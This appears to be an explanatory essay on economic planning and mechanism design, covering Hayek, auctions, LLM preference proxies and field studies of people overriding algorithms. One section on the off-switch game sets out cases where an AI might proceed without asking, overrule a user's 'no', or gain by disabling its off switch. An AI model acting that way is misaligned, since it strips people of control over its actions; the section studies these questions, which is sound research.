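Whoever controls the planner may not want the most efficient mechanism. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) warns that the choice of institution is likely to reflect the interests of its designer. For example, if a seller has no use for an object and bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the seller earns the most by refusing bids below 50, even though the object will sometimes go unsold. A planner that wanted revenue would hold back steel for the same reason.

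### Is this what Hayek meant?

Myerson and Maskin both present Hayek as a forerunner of mechanism design. Myerson credits him with the idea that economists should compare institutions as ways of communicating dispersed information. Hayek blamed mathematical economists for neglecting this, but Myerson thinks they lacked the right mathematics, which Hurwicz began to supply.

Maskin argues that Hayek anticipated some of the theory's main results, including one about incentives. Hayek had written that nobody had yet designed an alternative to the market in which people could choose their own pursuits and so freely use their own knowledge. In 1979 Peter Hammond proved a version of this for an economy with very many consumers, none of whom is affected by what the others consume. In such an economy, any efficient and incentive-compatible mechanism must lead to the same trades as a market, so a planner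 could at best copy the market. Maskin grants that Hayek did not foresee the VCG mechanism, which can provide shared goods such as bridges where markets fall short.

Other scholars think this praise misses Hayek's point. Caldwell, in *Hayek and Socialism*, warns that anyone who judges Hayek only by how far he anticipated later work on information will misunderstand his case against socialism. In *The Failed Appropriation of F.A. Hayek by Formalist Economics*, Boettke and O'Donnell object that economists' standard models assume that what different people know already fits together. Hayek wanted to explain how it comes to fit. In Liberty Matters' *Knowledge Lost in Information* (2017), Boettke extends the complaint to the research that Hurwicz began, arguing that such models leave out how people learn.

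The objection to a mechanism is that it can collect reports only about possibilities its designer has listed. The steel planner asks each workshop for one number, its productivity. Suppose B discovers that it could use offcuts that A throws away. B can report that it now needs less new steel, but B can't describe the offcuts to the planner with a number. In a market, B could offer to buy them.

Hammond's theorem does not answer this objection, because it also starts from a fixed list of goods. But a planner could still learn about the offcuts by inviting comments in people's own words, having a language model read them, and adding offcuts to the list. Making honest comments pay would be harder, because nobody can set a price for an idea before someone has had it. B would have to describe the idea and then trust the planner to reward it fairly.

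## How much must be communicated, and what machine learning adds

Even when everyone is honest, they have to work out and send their reports. In the steel example, each workshop sends only one number because the planner already knows the formula θq − q²/2. Real workshops use thousands of inputs, and the planner has no such formula for them. Economists have worked out the minimum number of messages an efficient plan needs.

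### The smallest set of messages

Suppose each workshop's value for steel can follow any curve, as long as each tonne adds less than the one before. Describing a curve exactly could take infinitely many numbers, but the planner can check a plan without the whole curve. It can announce 60 tonnes for A, 40 for B and a price of 20, and ask each workshop whether it would rather have a different amount at that price. If neither would, no other split is better. The announcement takes two numbers, the price and A's share, since B gets the rest.

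With n people trading k goods, one good can serve as money, so there are k − 1 prices. Each person's trades take another k − 1 numbers, because the budget determines the last one, and the final person's trades follow from everybody else's. The total is

(k − 1) + (n − 1)(k − 1) = n(k − 1)

so three people trading four goods need nine numbers.

Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in 1974 that no mechanism can verify an efficient allocation with fewer numbers than competitive prices need. James Jordan showed in 1982 that competitive prices are the only way to do this with so few numbers, if nobody may end up worse off than they would be without trading. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism*, a paper posted in 2004, extends the lower bound to economies with production.

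These results do not cover nonconvex economies, such as one with workshop B's furnace. They also exclude packing several numbers into one, such as sending 0.12 and 0.34 as 0.1324, because a tiny transmission error would then badly distort the numbers received. Walker's *On the informational size of message spaces* shows that Mount and Reiter's result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he finds most appealing, but not under others.

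The theorems give the number of messages needed to check a plan. Finding the plan usually takes more messages, because somebody has to try prices and adjust them. An AI planner with good forecasts might shorten the search by proposing a nearly correct plan and asking people to object where it is wrong.

The theorems count against a planner that demands a full description of every enterprise, but they do not favour markets over planners as such, since Lange's board would announce the same prices as a market would. They also leave out incentives. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that a mechanism generally needs more communication if it must also give people a reason to send the right messages.

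### When things are worth more together

Many goods come in whole units and are worth more in combination, like a press and its motor. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure guaranteed to find the best allocation of such goods must also find prices that support it, even if everybody is honest. These may have to be prices for whole bundles, and they may differ from person to person. L items form 2^L − 1 bundles, so 20 items can need 1,048,575 prices.

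Accepting a less than perfect plan may not reduce communication much. Suppose two workshops share 20 different machines. Fewer than ten machines are worth 0 to a workshop, and eleven or more are worth 1. A set of exactly ten is worth either 0 or 1, with no pattern to which. Giving everything to one workshop yields a total of 1, and the planner can get 2 only by finding a split that gives each workshop ten machines worth 1 to it. Nisan and Segal's theorem implies that any method guaranteed to achieve more than half of the best total must sometimes communicate at least 184,756 bits, or one yes or no for each possible set of ten.

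At the assumed typing speed, 184,756 bits would take about two hours to send. With 40 machines, the bound rises to 17 gigabytes, which would take 164 years to type. An AI agent could send that much in minutes. But with 100 machines the bound is about 10²⁹ bits, far more than all the world's computers could store. Somebody also has to work out what each set of machines is worth before an agent can report it.

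Nisan and Segal conclude that any efficient mechanism is "essentially" a price mechanism. This partly supports Mises, since a perfectly efficient planner could not avoid prices. But an ordinary market does not set a million bundle prices either, so it is not guaranteed to find the best allocation in such cases.

The theorem covers every conceivable pattern of values, but real patterns may be simpler. If the items are substitutes, one price per item is enough. If they are identical, like tonnes of steel, a nearly efficient split takes very little communication. So a planner could use far fewer messages if it knew what patterns people's values follow.

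### The US incentive auction

In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, moved part of the television spectrum to wireless internet. Some stations had to go off the air or move to a less desirable band, and the others had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017), written by advisers to the FCC, describes how the reallocation was designed. The problem involved 2,993 stations in the United States and Canada and 2.7 million constraints, each forbidding a pair of stations from using particular channels together. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal considered a central authority indispensable because so many decisions depended on one another.

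The FCC could have asked every station for its value and applied the VCG mechanism, but the advisers could not find the best national plan exactly, even with weeks of computing. With an approximate plan, some payments could have been wrong by several orders of magnitude, and stations might have gained by misreporting their values.

The FCC offered each station a high price and lowered it in steps. Before each cut, a program checked whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside the stations that had already chosen to stay on the air. If it could, the FCC offered the lower price, and the station either accepted it or left the auction and kept broadcasting. If it could not, the price froze, and the station would sell at that price if the auction ended there. The owner of a single station only had to stay in until the price fell below what the station was worth to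 them, although the option of moving to another band complicated the choice. Owners of several stations could sometimes gain by withholding one.

The program solved more than 96 per cent of its test problems within a minute, compared with about 80 per cent for the best existing solver of its type. If it ran out of time on a station, the auction treated that station as one that could not fit. That rule might make the FCC pay too much, but it could not produce an unworkable plan.

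In *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, Milgrom and Segal point out that clock auctions also protect the winners' privacy, because a station that sells never has to reveal the lowest price it would have taken. This reduces the planner's commitment problem, since a planner cannot use information against people if it never receives it.

The FCC first tried to clear 21 channels. The stations' prices totaled $86.4 billion, but wireless companies offered only $23.5 billion, so the FCC lowered its target. On the fourth attempt, it cleared 14 channels. TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* (2017) reports totals of 175 television stations, 50 wireless bidders and $19.8 billion in revenue. Broadcasters received $10.05 billion.

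The advisers compared the design with an ideal plan by simulating a region around New York small enough to solve exactly. The simulated auction removed stations worth between 0.8 and 10 per cent more than those removed under the ideal plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues later compared the real procedure with a hypothetical one in which the final number of channels was known from the start. Having to discover the number raised the value lost by between 5 and 26 per cent on average. Both evaluations relied on modelled station values, and the later one assumed that owners bid straightforwardly.

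The auction shows that a centre can carry out a very complicated reallocation while asking participants only simple questions. But station owners could judge their offers by their profits and by what similar stations had sold for. Congress and the FCC also decided whose values would count. The auction measured the loss from closing a station by what its owner would accept, so viewers' losses counted only as far as they affected that amount.

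### Learning which questions to ask

Wireless companies bidding for licences face Nisan and Segal's problem because a licence in one region can be worth more alongside one in the next. These licences are usually sold through a combinatorial clock auction, which relies on "demand queries", where bidders say which bundle they would choose at given prices. In a "value query", a bidder says how much one particular bundle is worth to them. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) describes value queries as impractical in most real auctions because answering them takes too much thought.

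Machine learning can reduce the number of value queries by choosing better ones. In *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024), a program trains a neural network on each bidder's answers and uses it to pick the next question. It starts with 40 demand queries, which show roughly what each bidder wants. It then asks up to 60 value queries about bundles the bidder has a good chance of winning. Both kinds are necessary, because in some auctions no number of demand queries can secure much more than half of the possible value.

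In a simulation of Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, this method lost 4.81 per cent of the possible value, compared with 7.53 per cent for the standard format. The real auction raised $5.27 billion, so a gain of two percentage points would have been worth over $100 million. In three simpler simulations, this method lost at most 0.04 per cent.

A hundred questions can be enough because the network relies on bidders' values following patterns. This does not contradict Nisan and Segal, since the program guarantees nothing if the values don't follow patterns. The simulated bidders also answered truthfully and knew what every bundle was worth to them. Real bidders could sometimes gain by lying, although Soumalias and colleagues argue that the incentives for honesty would be strong in practice.

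### Language models that answer for people

Some business schools use software to assign courses. Students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs that go well or badly together, but they rarely use the adjustments and sometimes make mistakes. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) supplement these entries with a paragraph in the student's own words. A student might write that she wants her classes close together so that she has a day off. A language model then compares possible schedules on her behalf, and a neural network learns her preferences from those comparisons.

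A single paragraph raised the value of the student's schedule by 19.3 per cent compared with using the form alone. An earlier system achieved a 14.2 per cent gain, but students had to answer 20 comparison questions themselves.

The proxy does not have to be very accurate. In theory the network can learn the student's true preferences if more than half of the proxy's answers are right, and every model in the tests was right more than 71 per cent of the time. But a proxy with a good average can still be usually wrong on a particular subject. If it misunderstands what students mean by a heavy workload, asking it more questions will only reinforce the error.

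Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, had language models interview people and bid for them in auctions of six items, such as tablets and headphones. A proxy that began with an open question reached 75 per cent of the best possible total value after two exchanges with its user, while an older method with fixed questions needed about ten. The proxy got a rough picture faster, but to learn a person's values exactly, the older method needed about ten fewer exchanges than a method that started with a language model.

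Both experiments used simulated participants. In the course experiment, another language model wrote the students' paragraphs from preset values, and every course had unlimited places, so students never competed for a seat. Huang and colleagues simulated 27 bidders and assumed that the bidders told their proxies the truth.

Evidence on whether simulated people behave like real ones is mixed. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites one study in which a GPT model chose more rationally than people did, and another in which language models showed human-like limits in changing markets. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues built a simulated copy of each participant from a two-hour interview. The copies reproduced the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants did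 two weeks later. That is impressive, but some participants had changed their answers by then.

Such changes are a problem for a proxy, because people often form preferences only after trying something. A student may discover in the second week of a course that she loves statistics. A proxy could predict this from the experience of similar people, but if it relies on an old interview and never offers her the course, she won't discover that she likes it and the proxy will get no evidence that she does. These experiments could not test whether a proxy would detect such a change, because the simulated people's values were fixed before the first question. A better experiment would let real people live with what their proxies chose, offer them some things the proxies had rejected, and then ask whether they wanted to change.

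Proxies can also reveal too much. A planner could test for this with the method in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), where one AI agent shops for headphones and another sells them. A separate model then reads the conversation and estimates the most the buyer would have paid. In one version, it reads the conversation with prices and phrases about the budget removed. If a planner can infer this much from its citizens' proxies, the citizens lose the kind of privacy that the FCC's auction gave its winners.

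### Rules found by training

Machine learning can also search for the mechanism itself. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2019), Dütting and colleagues trained a neural network to decide who wins an auction and what they pay. Training rewarded the network for revenue, the seller's objective, and penalised it for anything bidders could gain by lying. The network came close to the best auctions theorists had worked out, though bidders could still gain slightly by lying.

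The AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020, used machine learning to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. A planner, which could observe incomes but not skills, chose the tax rates and divided the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and planner learned together, so the workers kept adapting to the taxes. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes to pay less tax.

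The researchers trained the planner to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. In simulation, its taxes beat the Saez formula, a leading formula from economic theory, by 16 per cent on this measure. But when people recruited online played a version of the game, the planner's taxes achieved only about the same trade-off between equality and productivity as the Saez formula.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used people's votes as the objective. Four players received unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among them. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and every player puts in 1. The pool grows from 4 to 6.4. Dividing it equally or in proportion to the amounts contributed gives each player 1.6. Dividing it in proportion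 to the fraction of their money each player put in gives the rich player 0.4 and the others 2 each.

The researchers trained simulated players to imitate real ones, then trained a rule to win the simulated players' votes. The resulting rule reduced the initial inequality and penalised people who contributed little. Real players then tried it alongside standard rules, including the three above, and a majority preferred it. This is stronger evidence than the AI Economist's simulation, because real people judged the rule after living under it, if only for a short game. But a rule trained to win a majority can neglect a minority, and the researchers had already decided what the players could vote on, so nobody could vote to spend the pool on something else.

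In 2025 Koster and colleagues trained a planner for a shared resource that runs out if too few people give something back. The planner was more generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to people who kept everything. The researchers studied its behavior and wrote a simpler rule they could explain, which players preferred to the trained planner.

*LLM Economist* (Karten and colleagues, 2025) also studied taxes, but replaced the AI Economist's workers with up to a hundred language-model agents, with backgrounds drawn from US census statistics. A language model also set the taxes, which did better in the simulation than those from the Saez formula. The agents are more varied than the earlier simulated workers, but the AI Economist's result with real players is a reason to test the taxes on people before trusting the gain. If the planner and the population run on similar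 models, the simulated people may also be easier for the planner to predict than real ones.

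## What noncompliance tells a planner

When people depart from a planner's instructions, the planner gets information that auctions and questionnaires can miss, because those only collect answers to questions somebody thought to ask. Suppose the plan gives workshop B 40 tonnes of steel and B uses 55. There are four likely causes, and the planner's steel records would look the same in each case.

| Cause | Why B used 55 tonnes | What the planner might notice later |
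|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | B has found a better method | B's output rises by more than the old figures predict |
| Error | A clerk misread the order | B uses too little steel as often as too much |
| Self-interest | B pays nothing for steel | B departs from the plan only in its own favour |
| Disagreement about aims | B's staff think their ambulances matter more than A's products | B objects even when everyone agrees on the facts |

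The last column describes patterns over many periods, so it is little help with a single act. Output is the quickest check, because 55 tonnes are worth about 3,440 to B if its productivity is 90 and about 1,790 if it is still 60. But that evidence arrives only after B has used the steel, and B may control the output figures. Causes can also combine, since a manager who has found a better method still benefits from free steel and may ask for more than the method needs.

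*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) includes this ambiguity in a model of people who receive advice from an algorithm. The person may know things the algorithm does not, may want something different from its designer, and may make mistakes. A manager who hires an applicant against the algorithm's advice may have learned something in conversation, or may just like the applicant.

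### Leaving and complaining

People who object to a plan can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A worker who quits a factory and a shopper who stops buying its coats are both using exit. Exit is easy to count, and it is hard to fake because the person gives something up, but a planner can't tell from it why the person left. If a hundred drivers leave a delivery platform in a month, the cause could be the pay, the routes or a better offer from a rival.

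Complaints can explain why people don't follow the plan. A driver who writes that the app keeps sending lorries under a low bridge has identified what needs fixing. But complaining takes time, and everyone benefits from the fix whether or not they complained, so many people will leave it to others. Complaints are also easier to fake than departures.

Exit can weaken voice. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The state covered their losses, so managers had little reason to worry about losing customers. The customers who left were also the ones most likely to have complained if they had stayed.

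A planner for a whole economy would lose much of the information that exit provides, because people would have few other places to go. Complaints would also carry less weight without a threat to leave. Some forms of exit would remain, such as absenteeism, emigration and black-market trade.

### How much an override is worth

The burden of overriding a plan affects what the planner can learn from overrides. In a hypothetical example, there is a 10 per cent chance each period that B's productivity has risen from 60 to 90, but the planner cannot see whether it has. If B overrides the plan, the split changes from 60 tonnes for A and 40 for B to 45 for A and 55 for B. This change gains 225 if B's productivity has risen and loses 225 if it has not.

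| Overriding is | B overrides if productivity has risen | B overrides if it has not | Share of overrides that are right | Average gain per period from accepting all overrides | Chance of an unseen rise if B does not override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 80% | 20% | 31% | −22.5 | 2.7% |
| Modestly costly | 60% | 1% | 87% | about +11.5 | 4.3% |
| Heavily punished | 20% | 0.5% | 82% | about +3.5 | 8.2% |

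Over 100 periods in which B can override without penalty, B's productivity has risen in 10 on average, and B overrides in 8 of those. B also overrides in 18 of the 90 periods in which productivity has not risen. Only 8 of the 26 overrides are right, so a planner that accepts them all does worse than one that ignores them all. The planner misses 2 rises in the 74 periods without an override, or 2.7 per cent.

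A right override gains as much as a wrong one loses, so accepting every override is worthwhile only if more than half are right. At the start, no rise is nine times as likely as a rise, so B must be more than nine times as likely to override after a rise as without one. B is only four times as likely to do so when overriding carries no penalty, compared with 60 times under a modest penalty and 40 times under heavy punishment.

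Heavy punishment therefore leaves overrides credible but rare. The planner would receive only two or three in 100 periods, compared with about seven under a modest penalty, and its average loss from missed rises would be 18 per period instead of 9. A planner that judged its policy by the quality of the overrides it received might still be satisfied, since 82 per cent of them would be right.

Heavy punishment also makes silence less reassuring. Before B does anything, the chance of a rise is 10 per cent. If B then stays silent, the chance is still 8.2 per cent, so the planner has learned very little. A government that punishes its critics has the same difficulty interpreting silence.

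The steel example suggests how large a modest charge for overrides should be. If steel is free, the extra 15 tonnes are worth 187.5 to B when its productivity is 60 and 637.5 when it is 90. A charge between these two amounts would deter a selfish manager from a false override but not from a true one. The VCG mechanism sets a charge in this range, since B's payment rises by 412.5 when its share goes from 40 tonnes to 55. A fine of 1,000 would deter both kinds. Real managers misjudge their own productivity and care about other things, so no charge would perfectly separate true overrides from false ones.

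The best policy changes if the planner can check a claim before moving any steel. If checks are always right, free overrides gain 18 per period before the cost of checking and require 26 checks per 100 periods. Modestly costly overrides gain 13.5 and require about 7. Free overrides are better if a check costs less than about 24, so a planner with inexpensive checks should make it easy to object, even though most objections will be wrong.

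### When to ask and when to delegate

If B could request 55 tonnes without giving anything up, a selfish manager would do so in every period, and the planner would learn nothing from the request. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey information. In its model, the better-informed side in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and the reports are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

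For example, suppose the best amount of steel for B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tonnes, and B's manager always wants 10 tonnes more than the best amount. The planner cannot rely on an exact figure, because the manager would add 10 to it. But the manager can credibly report whether the best amount is above or below 30 tonnes. The planner then sends the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65 tonnes. If the best amount is exactly 30, the manager wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 the manager prefers 15, and above 30 prefers 65, so the manager has no reason to lie.

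In the steel example, the loss from a split that is wrong by x tonnes is x². The average loss is about 308 with this two-range report, compared with 833 if the planner hears nothing and always sends 50 tonnes. But if the planner lets the manager decide, B takes 10 tonnes too many every time, and the loss is only 100.

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) finds more generally that a superior does better by handing a decision to a better-informed subordinate than by asking for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the superior's uncertainty. In the example just given, delegation is better until the manager wants about 29 tonnes too many. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against a planner that lets people override it but reverses the overrides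 it disagrees with.

When the only uncertainty is whether B's productivity is 60 or 90, the conflict is too large for delegation to work. A selfish manager who could choose between 40 and 55 tonnes would always take 55, and the economy would lose an average of 180 per period.

Dessein's result may not hold if the superior doesn't know when interests conflict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested such a case in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, a laboratory experiment with 466 participants. A "manager" chose one of three projects, but only a "worker" knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, the project that was best for the worker was also best for the manager. In the fourth, the worker's favourite project gave the manager 10 points instead of a possible 120.

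Workers mostly told the truth when interests matched. When interests conflicted, they were open about it in at most 12 per cent of cases. A planner that trusted a workshop because its past reports were accurate could therefore be misled once the workshop's interests diverged from its own. Most managers kept the power to decide and relied on advice, however likely a conflict was. When the experimenters required them to delegate, managers let workers choose from an average of 2.6 projects if conflicts were rare and 1.7 if they were common.

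In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) add that delegation affects effort. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. Subordinates can gain real authority when their superior is overloaded. An AI planner that could review every decision would not be overloaded, so people might have less reason to look for improvements.

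### A machine that lets people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would benefit from letting a person overrule it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to stop it. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure of U.

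If the person stops the action only when U is negative, waiting is never worse than acting at once. Waiting is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an AI assistant that might book an expensive hotel for its user. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 90 per cent chance that she agrees, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. The gain is small because the assistant was already fairly sure that she would want the booking.

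A machine certain of U would gain nothing from waiting and would lose whenever the person stopped it by mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the person is not fully rational, the machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

People do make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

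gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s measures how steeply the person's chance of approving the action rises with its value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile if the machine is very unsure and the person's decisions closely follow the action's value, but not if the machine has good reason to be confident and the person often overrules it, as the toddler might.

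Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then do little of use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from, and an economic planner would have an enormous number.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result depends on the machine already trying to do what is best for the person, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. Neth's objection applies even to a machine with the right goal. The user's answer may be misleading, perhaps because she misjudges what she wants. If the chance of this is above about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better by booking the hotel without asking.

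Neth's example also shows that learning from an answer is different from deferring to it. An assistant that could hear the answer and then decide for itself would lose nothing by asking. But if 2 per cent of answers were misleading, it would book the hotel even after she said no. Whether the assistant obeys therefore depends on its initial beliefs, which Neth argues are presumably as hard to specify correctly as its goal.

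The original game also assumes that the person has all the information the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, only the user can see whether a computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can see which version some file-deleting code is written for. Code for the old version does little harm on the new one, but code for the new version crashes the old one. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking. So not asking can be best even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal. Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less.

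A planner and a workshop would often be in this position, because the planner knows about the rest of the economy and the workshop knows about itself. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. This is close to Hayek's choice between moving the knowledge and moving the decision.

Two further differences weaken the case for applying the game to an economy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. A planner with other sources, such as sensors, might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding. The game also gives the switch to the person whose welfare is the machine's goal, whereas B's manager represents only B and can gain from stopping a plan that is best for everyone else. The planner therefore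 has to estimate how often B's overrides are right.

### Learning from people who ignore advice

Noncompliance also makes it harder to tell whether a planner's advice is good. Suppose the planner recommends a new furnace setting and compares the workshops that adopt it with those that do not. The adopters may have been better run to begin with. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) cites a job training trial in which only 60 per cent of the workers assigned to training took it, while about 2 per cent of the control group got training anyway.

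The planner can avoid this bias by choosing at random who gets the recommendation and comparing people by what it recommended instead of by what they did. Statisticians call such a recommendation an instrument, meaning something that changes people's choices but affects the results only through those choices. The effect of the treatment is then

(average result with the recommendation − average result without it) ÷ (share treated with it − share treated without it)

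In the training trial, the denominator is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. If the people assigned to training had earned, hypothetically, $290 a year more on average, the training itself would have been worth $290 / 0.58 = $500 a year.

This works only if the recommendation has no other effect on the results. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that it fails if, for example, the recommendation changes how much effort people put into carrying out their decision. It also requires that nobody does the opposite of a recommendation simply because the planner made it. If the treatment helps some people more than others, the estimate covers only those whose choice the recommendation changed. Workshops that would refuse the new setting regardless do not affect the estimate, though some may have the best local reasons for refusing.

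If everybody ignores the recommendations, the planner cannot use them as an instrument. Ngo and colleagues propose letting people choose for themselves at first and recording the results. The planner then recommends what the evidence supports to most newcomers, but recommends the treatment to a random few regardless. People know this rule but not which group they are in. If the random group is small enough, even people who were sceptical of the treatment do best by following the advice. The planner must withhold earlier results from the people it advises, and could lose their trust by doing so.

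A planner could also choose its recommendations based on the behaviour they produce. If drivers always go faster than advised, advising a lower speed might get them to drive at the right one. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning such recommendations from past responses and tests it on simulated drivers. If the planner knows an upper limit on how often people deviate, it can rule out some recommendations before it looks at any responses.

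But the method assumes that people will keep responding to each recommendation in the same way. If workshops discovered that the planner was understating their steel allowance to offset their overuse, they would probably take even more. And a planner that corrected only for average overuse would miss the period in which B used more steel because its productivity had risen.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested advice designed around what people already know. In an online game, 1,083 participants each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Every applicant for an engineering job was good, and participants could see this. Using either piece of information perfectly, alone, would get 76 per cent of decisions right.

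| Advice | Decisions that were right | Decisions that went against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Algorithm built to be right as often as possible on its own | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Algorithm built for the non-engineering jobs | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The algorithm that people disobeyed more often led to better decisions, because it concentrated on the applicants they were unsure about and left them to judge the engineers. A planner that measured success by compliance would have chosen the worse algorithm. However, participants could earn a bonus only for correct decisions, so they had no financial reason to override good advice, whereas B's manager has one whenever steel is free.

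## Field studies of people who override algorithms

Shop managers and judges have old habits, heavy workloads and reputations to protect, so their overrides may be worse than those of the players in the online hiring game. To measure this in a real workplace, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the overrides. Some have had a company block overrides at random and compared the results. Others have relied on courts assigning similar cases to different judges.

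### Blocking overrides at random

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studies a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that a new product has a short sales history, so the tool has little data and a merchant may have better information.

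*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Each week, one program forecasts how much of each product will sell in each country at 15 possible discounts. Another then chooses a discount between 0 and 70 per cent to maximise profit at a given level of revenue. Category managers, who each look after a narrow range such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the chosen discount and can propose a deeper one. They may know about a trend that does not yet show in the sales figures, but they propose the same discount for every country, whereas the algorithm sets a separate one for each.

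The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. Huelden and colleagues ranked the managers' discounts by their predicted profit margins relative to those at the algorithm's prices, then blocked a random selection of the worse half without telling the managers. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked discounts at random, regardless of their predicted quality. Both experiments randomised by groups of similar products, so that blocking a discount on one pair of boots would not send customers to a similar pair in the comparison group.

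| Discounts that Zalando blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: worse half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better half | −51% | −32% |

These figures cover only products that managers wanted to discount. Across Zalando's whole range, blocking every discount had no significant effect on revenue or profit.

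The 237 per cent rise in profit started from a small base. With the managers' discounts, one half of the products in the first experiment would have made a loss, partly cancelling out the other half's profit. In the second experiment, blocking the same kind of discount raised profit by only about 11 per cent, give or take 19 points. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear effect to the smaller amount of data. But even the top of that range is only 30 per cent, so a shortage of data can't explain why the estimate was so much lower than in the first experiment, though a larger base might.

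Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, and blocking the cuts greatly reduced sales. Some of the extra profit may therefore have come at the expense of later weeks, when Zalando still had the unsold clothes.

The harmful discounts probably did badly in part because they were the same everywhere, and blocking them made prices vary more between countries. Huelden and colleagues explain the valuable discounts differently. Managers can exceed the algorithm's safety limits, such as a cap on how much a price can change in a week. In these cases the company's own forecast also supported a deep discount, but the limits kept the algorithm from choosing it. If this explanation is right, the managers' value came partly from being allowed to take more risk than the algorithm, and partly from their additional knowledge.

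### Limiting how often people can override

A company can also limit how often people override an algorithm. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An AI system decides how much of each product to restock. The study randomly assigned workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two reductions per machine at each restock.

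Unlimited overrides reduced stock by 1.95 per cent but also reduced sales by 1.19 per cent. The limit of two reduced stock by 1.28 per cent, about two-thirds as much, without reducing sales.

The limit worked because it made workers choose which products to override. A worker who can change every line of an order may cut drinks that are about to sell out along with those nobody buys. If she can make only two changes, she has reason to save them for the products she is surest about, much as a modest charge would discourage workshop B from asking for steel it doesn't need. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that workers under the limit picked better products to override. The gains were largest for experienced workers and, as in the car-parts experiment, for products in their growth stage.

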